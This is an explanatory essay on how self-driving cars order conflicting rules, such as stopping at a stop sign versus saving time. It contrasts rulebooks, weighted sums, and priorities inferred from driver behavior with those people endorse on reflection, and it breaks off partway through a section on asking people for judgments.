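# Revealed and endorsed priorities in machine rule hierarchies

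## Rule hierarchies and how they are inferred from behavior

A rule hierarchy is a set of rules with an order that determines which one gives way when they conflict. Any machine that has to obey several rules needs such an order. A self-driving car, for example, has to avoid collisions, follow traffic law, keep its passengers comfortable and get them to their destination, and these aims can conflict on ordinary streets. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, describes two cases from real traffic. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. A Tesla crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which made the ride more comfortable. Both cars put another aim above a lane rule. Most people would probably accept the swerve immediately but want more justification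 for crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

The order of priority in a rule hierarchy can come from a programmer's judgment, from a regulator, or from records of what people do. Drivers, for example, regularly settle conflicts between rules, and a program can infer the order behind their choices so that no one has to write it down. But people often put speed or convenience above law and safety, and the same people may reject that order when asked about it. It is then unclear which order the machine should use.

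### The empty stop sign

A driver reaches a stop sign with a clear view in both directions and no cross traffic. Three rules apply: the driver must avoid collisions, come to a full stop, and keep travel time short. Rolling through at jogging pace would save a few seconds without causing a collision, but it would break the law. In 2022, Tesla recalled a driver-assistance feature that rolled through stop signs.

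No way of driving does best on all three rules here, so a programmer who gives the car the rules without ranking them hasn't specified what it should do.

Some illustrative numbers make the conflict exact. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Rule | What the score measures | Full stop | Rolling stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | energy transferred in a crash | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop | lowest speed before the line, in km/h | 0 | 8 |
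| Short travel time | seconds needed to clear the intersection | 9 | 6 |

### Rulebooks

The table is half of a rulebook, the formal rule hierarchy that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They define a rule as a function r that assigns a violation score r(x) ≥ 0 to every possible outcome x. Zero means full compliance, and a larger score means a worse violation. For a car, an outcome is a trajectory, the path of the car and of everyone around it through time.

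How violations are scored matters because a rule should still influence behavior when it has to give way. Censi and colleagues use the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the score is 0 below the limit and 1 above it, then when a car has to speed, a brief violation scores the same as a long one. Counting the time above the limit gives the longer violation a worse score. Similarly, measuring a car's lowest speed before the stop line distinguishes creeping past the stop sign from ignoring it.

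A rulebook also ranks its rules. Censi and colleagues require only that the ranking be a pre-order, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules may share a rank or have no ranking between them.

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose the order at the stop sign is no collision, then full stop, then travel time. The full stop does worse than the roll on travel time, 9 against 6, but better on the higher-ranked stop rule, 0 against 8, so it is at least as good as the roll. The roll is not at least as good as the full stop, because it does worse on the stop rule and both trajectories score zero on no collision, the only higher-ranked rule. The full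 stop is therefore strictly better. If the two lower rules are swapped, the same steps favor the roll.

If the rulebook does not rank full stop against travel time, both checks fail, so the trajectories are incomparable and whoever builds the car chooses between them. Censi and colleagues want this freedom so that a shared rulebook can fix the few priorities that matter to everyone and leave the rest open. They prove that adding a priority later never reverses a strict comparison the rulebook already contained.

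Real rulebooks are longer. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals. Nineteen rules can be ranked strictly from top to bottom in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways, and Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders at more than 10³⁵. Both are too many to inspect by hand. Chang and colleagues sort their rules into seven groups and rank the groups, and Censi and colleagues suggest learning some of the priorities from data.

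A planning program has to pick one trajectory, so any two trajectories must be comparable. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) ensures this by requiring a total order, in which rules of equal rank form a group and every group ranks above or below every other. To compare two trajectories, the method takes the highest-ranked rule that each one violates, and the trajectory whose rule ranks lower is better. If the two rules have the same rank, the trajectory with the smaller violation score for that group is better. A group's score is the largest score among its rules. If the scores tie, the comparison moves down to the lower-ranked rules.

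*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference version, treated the two tied trajectories as equivalent, without comparing them on lower-priority rules. For example, if the full-stop rule ranks above travel time and two cars both roll past the stop sign at 8 km/h, the conference version ranks them equally even when one then drives more slowly. The later version prefers the quicker car.

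The total order also sets the sequence in which the planner relaxes rules. The planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest group and tries again, then the next group up, then both together, and so on toward the top. For example, the car at the stop sign cannot both stop and meet a target of 6 seconds. If that target ranks lowest, the planner drops it and the car stops.

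### Lexicographic order and weights

When each rule has its own rank, a rulebook compares trajectories lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. A lower rule counts only when the trajectories tie on every higher rule, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. Most people want this from a rule against hitting pedestrians, but it looks stranger for rules further down the ranking. If making a full stop ranks above travel time, a car should come to a complete halt even if rolling at 1 km/h would somehow save an hour.

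The usual alternative is a weighted sum. The stop rule gets a weight w₁ per km/h, travel time gets a weight w₂ per second, and the car chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. The collision rule also has a weight, but its term is zero here. The total is 8w₁ + 6w₂ for the roll and 9w₂ for the full stop, so the car rolls whenever 3w₂ is greater than 8w₁. Saving enough time can therefore offset any violation. Chang and colleagues point out that several established driving benchmarks, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, combine their measures in this way, and object that the weights don't specify which objective has priority over which.

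Large enough weights can imitate a ranking if each rule is simply kept or broken. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 work for the three rules at the stop sign, since breaking both lower rules gives a penalty of 3 and breaking the top one gives a penalty of 4. Chang and colleagues use this doubling scheme to grade how badly a test run went. The scheme fails when scores come in degrees. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, recall the standard result that no single numerical reward function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. Each speed at the stop line would need its own interval of the number line to hold all the travel times that might go with it, and these intervals could not overlap. The number line has room for only countably many such intervals, but there are uncountably many speeds.

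The choice between a single reward function and a lexicographic model limits which priorities an analyst can find in the data. Hüyük and colleagues fitted both to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by decisions about which patients in the United States received a donor liver, using two criteria, need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the transplant would add). The single reward function gave a constant exchange rate, with a day of need counting for about 1.6 days of benefit, so enough extra benefit could outweigh any difference in need. The lexicographic model gave need a near-absolute priority that a constant exchange rate cannot represent: above a difference of roughly 65 days in need, no amount of benefit could compensate. Hüyük and colleagues find this consistent with American practice, in which organs are offered according to how sick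 patients are, and clinicians consider benefit when they accept or refuse an offer.

### Inferring the order from 100 drivers

Suppose nobody writes down the order of priorities at the stop sign, and a program has to infer it. A camera records 100 approaches with no cross traffic. The driver rolls through in 80 and stops in 20. The program compares two possible orders, one that ranks travel time above a full stop and one that does the reverse. It also has to allow for error, because drivers who always followed the same order would either all roll through or all stop. It assumes that each driver independently follows the order with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

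If travel time ranks higher, each roll has probability 0.9 and each stop 0.1, so the record of 80 rolls and 20 stops has probability 0.9⁸⁰ × 0.1²⁰. If the full stop ranks higher, the record has probability 0.9²⁰ × 0.1⁸⁰. The first probability is 9⁶⁰ times the second, or about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ times. A program that starts with even odds therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to drivers ranking travel time above the full stop.

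The number is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only two candidates, and even the better one fits badly. At a 10 percent error rate, only about one record in 500 would contain 20 or more stops. An error rate of 20 percent fits best and lowers the odds to 4⁶⁰, about 10³⁶. A population in which four in five drivers rank time first and the rest rank the stop first would explain the record equally well without any errors. The record also contains no evidence about where drivers rank collisions, because both ways of driving scored zero on that rule every time.

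The weighted version instead interprets the same record using the logistic choice model, which Hüyük and colleagues trace to the economist Daniel McFadden. In that model, the log odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in their rewards. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, an 80 percent rolling rate implies a difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. In the table's terms, 3w₂ − 8w₁ ≈ 1.39. This equation has two unknowns, so the program would also need data from intersections with different time savings to work out each weight.

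The 20 stops are mistakes under the ranked model, but under the weighted model they show how close the choice was. One way to tell the models apart is to reduce the time saved by rolling from three seconds to half a second. The weighted model would then predict more stops, while the ranked model would predict the same share of rolls as before.

The difference hardly matters for the car here. Under either model, a car that always takes the best-scoring trajectory will roll through this stop sign every time, even though a fifth of the drivers it learned from stopped.

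### What the inference takes for granted

Both calculations assume, through their error rate, that what drivers do most often is what they mean to do. Drivers who rank the full stop above travel time but fail to act on that ranking 80 percent of the time, from habit or inattention, would produce the record with probability 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰. Drivers who rank travel time first and err 20 percent of the time would produce it with the same probability, so more footage of the same intersection cannot separate the two groups. The program infers "time above full stop" only because its designer excluded error rates above one half.

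An error rate of 80 percent would be absurd for random slips, but less so for a habit that pulls nearly everyone in the same direction. The list of rules can also mislead. A driver may roll instead of stopping because a truck is close behind and a sudden stop feels dangerous. The program has only three rules available, so it has to attribute that roll to travel time.

*A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) presents a method for extracting readable rules from recorded driving, and explicitly assumes that every demonstration is correct and represents ideal behavior. One of its example rules is that a car approaching a stop sign should eventually stop. Under the same assumption, rolling through the stop sign would count as ideal for the 100 drivers above. This is not a problem when the demonstrations are good, but someone has to check that they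 are, using a standard that does not come from the demonstrations.

Hüyük and colleagues note that people do not always act well by other people's judgment or even by their own, and that a machine trained to reproduce such behavior can at best reproduce its faults. As an alternative, they tested inferring rewards from an expert's comparisons in a simulation of cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians chose at random half the time, and a simulated expert compared the resulting treatment courses in pairs. Rewards inferred from the clinicians' actions predicted the expert's preferences 88.1 percent of the time. Rewards inferred from the expert's comparisons did so 89.1 percent of the time with a single reward function and 92.4 percent with a lexicographic pair.

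Asking for judgments helped a little, though less than getting the form of the model right. However, the simulated faults were random noise, which tends to average out over many cases. Drivers who roll through stop signs all err in the same direction, if they err at all, so averaging over them increases the program's confidence without correcting any error.

### Priorities and norms

"What people want" can mean three different things. The revealed priority is the ranking of rules that best explains what people do. At the stop sign, it ranks saving time above making a full stop. The stated priority is the ranking people give when asked, whether or not they have thought about it. Several of the 80 drivers who rolled through the stop sign might well say that the full stop matters more. The endorsed priority is the ranking people would stand by after reflecting on relevant information, such as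 how often crashes happen at such intersections.

Nobody can observe an endorsed priority directly, but surveys, careful discussion and behavior all give evidence about it. People do not always endorse putting the law first. After looking at the crash figures, one driver might resolve to stop every time, while another might conclude that the intersection should have a yield sign and keep rolling through without guilt.

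Research on driving already collects separate evidence on actions and on judgments. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) distinguish demonstrations, which record how people drive, from preference data, which record how people judge driving they watch. They built a preference dataset by showing pairs of simulated videos to 65 annotators with driving experience in North America, who picked the more reasonable driving in each pair. This gave 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs. The annotators were in no hurry themselves, and Helou and colleagues concede that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. Speed and comfort are also what tempt a driver to roll through a stop sign. The scenarios contain no stop signs, so the dataset cannot settle the running example.

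These judgments are stated priorities, and the annotators often disagreed. On 326 of the pairs, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same side. A rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data matched the annotators' aggregate verdict on 78.9 percent of the pairs it could compare, while the median annotator matched it 84.1 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues later reached 80.9 percent on the same dataset with their own ranking, and about 86 percent when they refitted the order of the groups for each scenario while keeping safety on top. In one scenario, pedestrians walked close to the car. The default ranking favored swerving to give them room, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suspect that the annotators cared about who had caused the problem. If so, such judgments partly reflect something other than an order among the listed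 rules.

Psychologists draw a distinction between norms that resembles the one between revealed and endorsed priorities, though priorities belong to a person or group and norms describe a situation that many people share. A descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation, and an injunctive norm is what most people think one ought to do. If 80% of drivers filmed at a stop sign roll through it and 20% stop, rolling through is the descriptive norm. The injunctive norm could still be a full stop, and the footage would look the same. A rule hierarchy inferred from behavior therefore follows the descriptive norm, even when most people think they ought to act differently.

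People disagree about which order of priority to build into a machine's rules. Some think the machine should copy the order people act on, because their conduct is the best evidence of what they want and of what other road users expect. Others think designers should correct that order toward what people endorse on reflection. A third group thinks regulators should set the order after public deliberation, instead of designers inferring it from individuals.

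## The case for copying the priorities people act on

Four independent arguments support building people's revealed priorities into a machine. The first is that people's choices are better evidence of their values than their statements. The second is that the rule drivers and police actually follow differs from the written one. The third is that drivers' habits reflect knowledge that no rule-writer has listed. The fourth is that overriding users treats them like children and may push them back to something more dangerous.

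### Choices as evidence of what people value

A driver loses nothing by saying in a survey that full stops matter. At an empty intersection, making a full stop takes three seconds, and rolling through carries a small risk of a fine. People who trust behavior over talk conclude that the choice at the intersection is better evidence, because the driver had something to lose. The economist Murray Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that action is the only way to discover what a person desires.

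Economists call the formal version of this idea revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to Paul Samuelson, who tried in 1938 to rid economics of utility, because most economists thought nobody could measure it, and put conditions on choices instead. In simplified form, someone who picks x when y is available must never pick y when x is available. A driver breaks this condition if she rolls through a stop sign when she could have stopped, and on another day stops when she could have rolled through.

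A driver can satisfy that condition and still have no consistent order. She might roll when the only alternative is creeping, creep when the only alternative is stopping, and stop when the only alternative is rolling. She faces each pair only once, so she never reverses a choice, but no ranking of the three fits what she did. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a consumer whose choices contain no such cycles behaves as if maximizing a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices.

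Economists fit a function to observed choices and use it to predict choices in new situations. A car designer needs something similar, because a car must have an order of priority for intersections that nobody has filmed. But the conditions for fitting such a function require only that the choices be consistent, so a driver who rolled through every stop sign out of habit would meet them.

### What a choice leaves open

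Samuelson wanted to define preferences by choices, with no reference to anything in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. The case for copying requires only that choices be good evidence of preferences, and usually better evidence than what people say.

Even this weaker claim has a problem, because choices also depend on beliefs. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Similarly, a driver doing 38 mph in a 30 mph zone may care more about time than about the limit, or may put the limit first and think it is 40. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others conclude that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who also knows what the chooser believed.

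Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but uses them only to describe the options. As Beck explains Thoma's proposal, the description must fit what the chooser believes and include any perceived feature that would change the choice. On that description, the mistaken driver chose 38 mph in what she took to be a 40 mph zone, and her preference can still be just what she does or would choose. Beck objects that this reintroduces motives. A feature changes someone's choice because she cares about it, so an analyst who looks for the right features is already looking for what motivates her.

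Anyone who lists the rules for a rulebook faces the same difficulty. The stop-sign program, for example, had no rule for a truck close behind. Without settling the philosophical dispute, the designer can compare how drivers approach the sign with and without a truck behind them, and add a rule if the truck makes a difference.

Footage from a narrow range of situations is a bigger problem. Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. Someone who watched her only on ordinary days could explain every choice with a function that always ranks coffee first, but would be wrong about meeting days. Similarly, footage of empty stop signs fits both drivers who always put saving time above a full stop and drivers who do so only when nobody is around.

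A designer therefore needs to know what drivers would do in other circumstances and with other beliefs. The philosopher Francesco Guala defines preferences in roughly these terms, as dispositions that depend on belief and may have many causes. Other critics complain that "she rolled because she preferred to" explains nothing if preferring just means choosing. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that these critics assume the wrong view of explanation, and that revealed preferences can explain by unifying many choices. Someone who only wants to predict what drivers will do can probably ignore that dispute.

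Amartya Sen's objection matters more for the machine, because it concerns what a ranking means once somebody has found it. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize her view of what should be done and describe her actual choices. He asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

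Sen thinks people's choices can't show what makes them better off, partly because people act on commitments. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If knowing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. A driver who stops at an empty intersection purely because she thinks she should may be acting from commitment. Her stop is good evidence that she ranks the stop rule above saving time, but poor evidence that stopping makes her better off.

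The evidence also depends on who bears the risk. A speeding driver keeps all the time she saves but shares the risk with everyone nearby, so we can't infer from her speed what the others would accept.

### The working rule of the road

On many American roads, drivers follow a looser rule than the posted speed limit. In *Going the Speed Limit*, the technology writer Brad Templeton observes that almost every driver speeds regularly. Police very rarely ticket anyone for going 1 mph over the limit, many drivers feel safe from tickets up to about 9 mph over, and most officers would rather catch the one driver who is weaving and racing. On French motorways, he says, almost nobody exceeds the 130 km/h limit, reportedly because the police will ticket any excess. These are Templeton's impressions, not measurements.

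The argument for copying starts from the gap between posted speed limits and actual practice. If legislators set limits expecting police to use discretion, the posted number is only part of the rule, and police discretion is the rest. A car that holds to exactly 65 mph then follows a rule that nobody around it follows, and other drivers notice. In 2015 the car-parts maker Delphi sent a prototype from San Francisco to New York that obeyed every traffic law, even where this held up traffic. A Delphi director later told a conference about the obscene gestures his team had received, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*.

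In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. He said that driving slower than surrounding cars that were speeding could be dangerous, so the Google car would accelerate to keep up, according to BBC News' *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*. ITS International's *Google’s self-driving cars can ‘exceed the speed limit to aid safety’* (2014) adds that the cars mostly stayed within the limit and exceeded it only when traffic conditions warranted. Britain's Department for Transport responded that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars, according to Road Safety GB's *Google’s driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014).

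Dolgov's reason for Google's policy doesn't depend on revealed priorities, although the policy looks like a clear case of copying. A car whose rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, the speed limit second and travel time third will still exceed the speed limit to match traffic if doing so lowers the risk of a collision.

MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post on a law review's blog, describes a similar case. A car merging onto a road could avoid trouble by accelerating slightly past the speed limit. If its software never allows that, the car may have to brake hard when human drivers don't expect it. The post argues for giving manufacturers some leniency because safety comes first. That is a good reason not to rank the law above safety, but it doesn't justify speeding on an empty road to get home sooner.

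The tolerated margin is the only part of this argument that supports copying, and that support is weaker than it looks. Driving 70 in a 65 zone is still illegal when an officer ignores it. She may be allowing for a moment's inattention, but a computer that can hold a steady speed doesn't need that allowance. Or she may have worse offenders to catch. She can also stop someone for driving at the same speed in fog, while a car that always adds 5 mph would still do 70.

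Templeton himself treats speeding cars as a second-best solution. In his blog post *The numbers say let Robocars exceed the speed limit*, he writes that the right answer is the French one, a limit that few people disobey, and he defends speeding only until other countries get there. His arguments about stop signs and "no turn on red" signs start from the purpose of the rules and have little to do with copying human drivers. He would let a self-driving car roll through a stop sign when its sensors give it a full picture of the intersection and nobody is near, and he stresses that a human driver wouldn't be so careful. He also argues that a programmer can build the reason for each "no turn on red" sign into the car, so that it can turn when the reason doesn't apply.

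### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Traffic codes set the order of turns at a four-way stop but give little guidance on how firmly to claim one. Google's engineers found that a car that was too polite could wait a long time while other drivers took its turn. As Templeton tells it, they programmed the car to go on its turn even if another driver was trying to take it, and to yield eventually if that driver kept coming. They also let the car edge into the oncoming lane, when safe, to get around a double-parked truck.

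Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* that a car that drives like a human should be easier to predict. Human drivers rely on unspoken norms that traffic laws cannot entirely codify, and other road users have come to expect small signals, such as a slight change of speed that shows a willingness to cooperate.

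Engineers can extract this knowledge through behavior cloning, in which a car learns to reproduce the actions of human drivers, or by inferring the reward or utility function behind those actions. The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) covers both approaches. A car trained by behavior cloning can learn how far people edge forward at an intersection without anyone writing a rule for it. But it can learn their bad habits just as easily, and it has no list of priorities that people can inspect.

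These are better reasons to copy how people carry out a maneuver than to copy which aim they put first. Other drivers go ahead of a car that hesitates, and a self-driving car can account for that whether it ranks obeying the law above or below saving time.

Wang and colleagues describe running red lights as normal but dangerous, and they built a driving system that puts safety first by design. They judge how considerate a car is by counting how often it violates other people's right of way. They avoid inferring from data how selfish each driver is, because an aggressive driver may have an urgent reason to hurry. They report that in the CARLA driving simulator, their system increased the minimum time gap to other vehicles by 41.8 percent, raised average speed by 2.5 percent and cut average acceleration by 23.5 percent. Those figures suggest that a car can move more smoothly through traffic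 without giving up a priority its designers chose. But simulations can't show whether real drivers find the car easier to predict.

Much current work captures less of this knowledge than the argument implies. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers systems that learn by trial and error in the same simulator. Most of them optimize for completing the task and have no explicit check on traffic rules, so it is uncertain whether their maneuvers are legal. Their models of other road users are also too uniform and ignore cultural differences and driver habits, so a car trained with them has little chance to learn local customs.

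Local behavior sometimes bears on the ranking itself. If nearly everyone rolls through one stop sign but stops at the next, they may know that the city put up the first sign for a school that has since closed, or they may not have noticed the driveway behind the hedge. The pattern is a good reason to check whether the sign is still needed.

### Overriding the driver

Templeton argues that people generally don't want their technology to disobey them or enforce the law against them. The objection is partly moral, because overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good is paternalistic. If she may decide how to drive her own car, she also seems entitled to decide how it drives itself when she is the passenger.

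The other part is a prediction that a driver whose car won't speed may take the wheel herself, or never buy the car, and then be in more danger than if the car had sped. Templeton works this out with figures he calls arbitrary guesses. He assumes that in 360 million miles of highway driving, self-driving cars would have one fatal crash if held to 65 mph and 1.2 at 75 mph, while human drivers at 75 mph would have 2.

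Now let s be the share of miles on which people with speed-limited cars take over and drive at 75. The expected number of fatal crashes is (1 − s) × 1 + s × 2, or 1 + s. This exceeds 1.2 once s is above 0.2. So if people would take over for more than a fifth of the miles, the cars that speed on request are safer overall.

The same reasoning works with other guesses. If r is the crash rate of the faster self-driving car and h is that of the human driver, both as multiples of the speed-limited car's rate, the break-even share is (r − 1)/(h − 1). Templeton notes that the severity of a crash rises with the square of the impact speed, so it increases by about a third from 65 to 75 mph. If fatal crashes rose by as much, the break-even share would also be a third, with h at 2. If human drivers were five times as dangerous as the speed-limited car, the share would fall to 5 percent at Templeton's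 original r of 1.2, so fewer returns to manual driving would be enough to outweigh the benefit of the speed limit.

Templeton also counts time. On his assumptions, passengers waste about 282 years of waking life over those 360 million miles at 65 mph and about 246 years at 75 mph. The faster cars save 36 years but cause 0.2 more deaths, which he puts at roughly 8 years of lost life. He accepts that people may see a death as far more tragic than the same number of hours lost a little at a time by many people. A designer who ranks safety lexicographically first can't trade safety for time, but she can accept the argument about drivers who take the wheel, because it compares deaths with deaths.

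That argument assumes that people can take over the driving. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't, though she can choose a human driver next time.

Templeton wants the car to do what its own user asks, and a car that copies the majority may not do that. Of the 100 drivers filmed at the stop sign, 20 stopped, but a car that had learned from all 100 would roll through even with one of those 20 on board. The moral objection to paternalism is weaker for speed limits, because they also protect people outside the car, and a car that obeys them for those people's sake isn't being paternalistic toward its owner. The objection is stronger for choices that mainly affect the passenger, such as how gently the car brakes or which route it takes.

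### From what people do to what a machine should do

An old objection, usually credited to David Hume, is that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, so even complete knowledge of people's priorities would not by itself establish what a machine's priorities should be. Defenders of copying can accept this, but they have to add a premise, for example that a machine should serve what its users value. They can then use the record of people's behavior to determine what users value. The premise needs a defense, but so does any premise used to justify a different order of priorities.

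However, a record of what people do cannot reveal their priorities without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that a program watching someone whose rationality is unknown cannot uniquely separate what the person wants from how the person plans. Footage of drivers failing to stop at a stop sign, for example, fits drivers who put time first as well as drivers who mean to stop but usually fail. Watching them in more situations doesn't settle which explanation is right. Preferring simple explanations doesn't either, and can still leave the program badly wrong about what they want. The program needs normative assumptions that nobody can deduce from observation alone.

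Copying the priorities people act on requires a value judgment, which is a problem for anyone who favors copying because it seems neutral. Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before inferring a priority from the footage, even if that decision looks like an error rate in a program.

It is less awkward for people who only want machines to learn from behavior. Costly choices are evidence of what people value, and human driving contains information that rule-writers lack. Despite the objections, both arguments are still reasons to collect the data, but neither is enough to rank time above the law. The margin by which authorities let drivers exceed the speed limit could justify that ranking where they would allow machines the same margin. The risk of losing users could also justify it, if enough of them would drive themselves instead and the faster car is nearly as safe as the slower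 one. Templeton's essay assumes figures for both the number of users who would do this and the difference in safety, but the case for letting cars speed depends on measuring them.

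## The case for correcting toward what people endorse on reflection

A person can smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to illustrate that a program can predict someone's behavior well without identifying what she values. A machine that copied the smoker's revealed priorities would keep buying her cigarettes, while people who favor correction would want it to help her quit. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car should follow the order of rules that drivers would endorse on reflection, even if they drive by a different one.

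### Second-order desires and informed preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the smoker's kind of conflict in 1971. She has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires, that the first one not determine what she does. A driver who rolls through stop signs but wishes she were someone who stops has a milder version of the same conflict. Another driver may roll through them and be happy about it, and a camera would record the same behavior from both.

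Second-order desires can rest on false beliefs. A driver may be happy to roll through stop signs only because she thinks crashes there are very rare. Theories of informed preference are therefore based on what she would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asks instead what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. The two tests can give different answers. A fully informed version of the driver who never misjudged a gap might happily roll through the sign herself, but want her actual self, who misjudges some gaps, to stop.

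*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction in economics between revealed preferences and normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to diverge: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that play out over time. At least three of these apply to rolling through a stop sign. Many drivers do it out of habit without deciding to, few have crashed at a stop sign, and rolling saves time now at the risk of a crash later.

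Beshears and colleagues illustrate their argument with savings and investment, and some of their remedies work less well for driving. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) summarizes one remedy as giving more weight to the choices people settle on after long experience, since first choices are usually further from what serves them. That makes sense when experience brings feedback, but a driver can roll through a thousand stop signs without a crash and learn mainly that rolling saves time.

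In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives three objections to having an AI follow revealed preferences. People want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had little learn to want less. He adds that behavior is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, so it reveals little about emergencies. This is a serious gap for a self-driving car, because the order of its rules matters most in emergencies.

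*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but research practice does not yet reflect this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment, chosen partly by citation count, and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in.

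### Modeling the mistakes

One way to correct an inferred order is to model the mistakes people make and have a program account for them. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much less weight to anything that isn't immediate. In their model, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and the delay in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count for about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100.

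Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. She is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would change her mind too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

To infer preferences from such walks, the program considers many possible agents, which differ in their tastes, beliefs, discount rate and level of random error, and in whether they are naive, foresighted or free of discounting. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be for each agent, then uses the results to calculate how probable each agent is given the walk. In one test the agent went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, by the longer route. A program that assumes only random error infers that the agent prefers donuts and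 treats the cafe visit as noise. The program that allowed for temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent also inferred a preference for the cafe. That result has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. The comparison also measures whether the program agrees with onlookers, who might be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

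The stop sign example shows what this method could do and what data it would need. Suppose rolling through gives a driver a benefit of 1 at the line and a drawback of 1.5, in regret or risk, one moment later. With k = 1, the drawback counts for only 0.75 when she reaches the line, so she rolls. Ten moments earlier, the benefit counted for 1/11, or 0.091, and the drawback for 1.5/12, or 0.125, so she planned to stop. Without discounting, stopping is better for her by 0.5. A program with all this data could infer that she values stopping more, although she rolls every time.

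However, the footage of 100 drivers shows only what they did at the line, where this driver looks the same as one who doesn't mind rolling. Beth's detour showed that she wanted to avoid temptation. A driver might show the same by setting a speed limiter before leaving home, when she isn't yet in a hurry. A designer who wants to correct for temptation needs records of choices like these.

### Asking for judgments

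A designer can also ask people to judge driving instead of observing what drivers do. The 65 annotators who compared pairs of simulated driving videos made judgments of this kind. The wording of the question can change the answers a lot.

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers never saw the code and only reported whether each feature was present. The researchers counted any item with at least one prohibited feature as a violation. Another group read the code, decided whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified the verdict. Each code had 2,000 photos or comments to judge, and 20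 people labeled each item in each condition.

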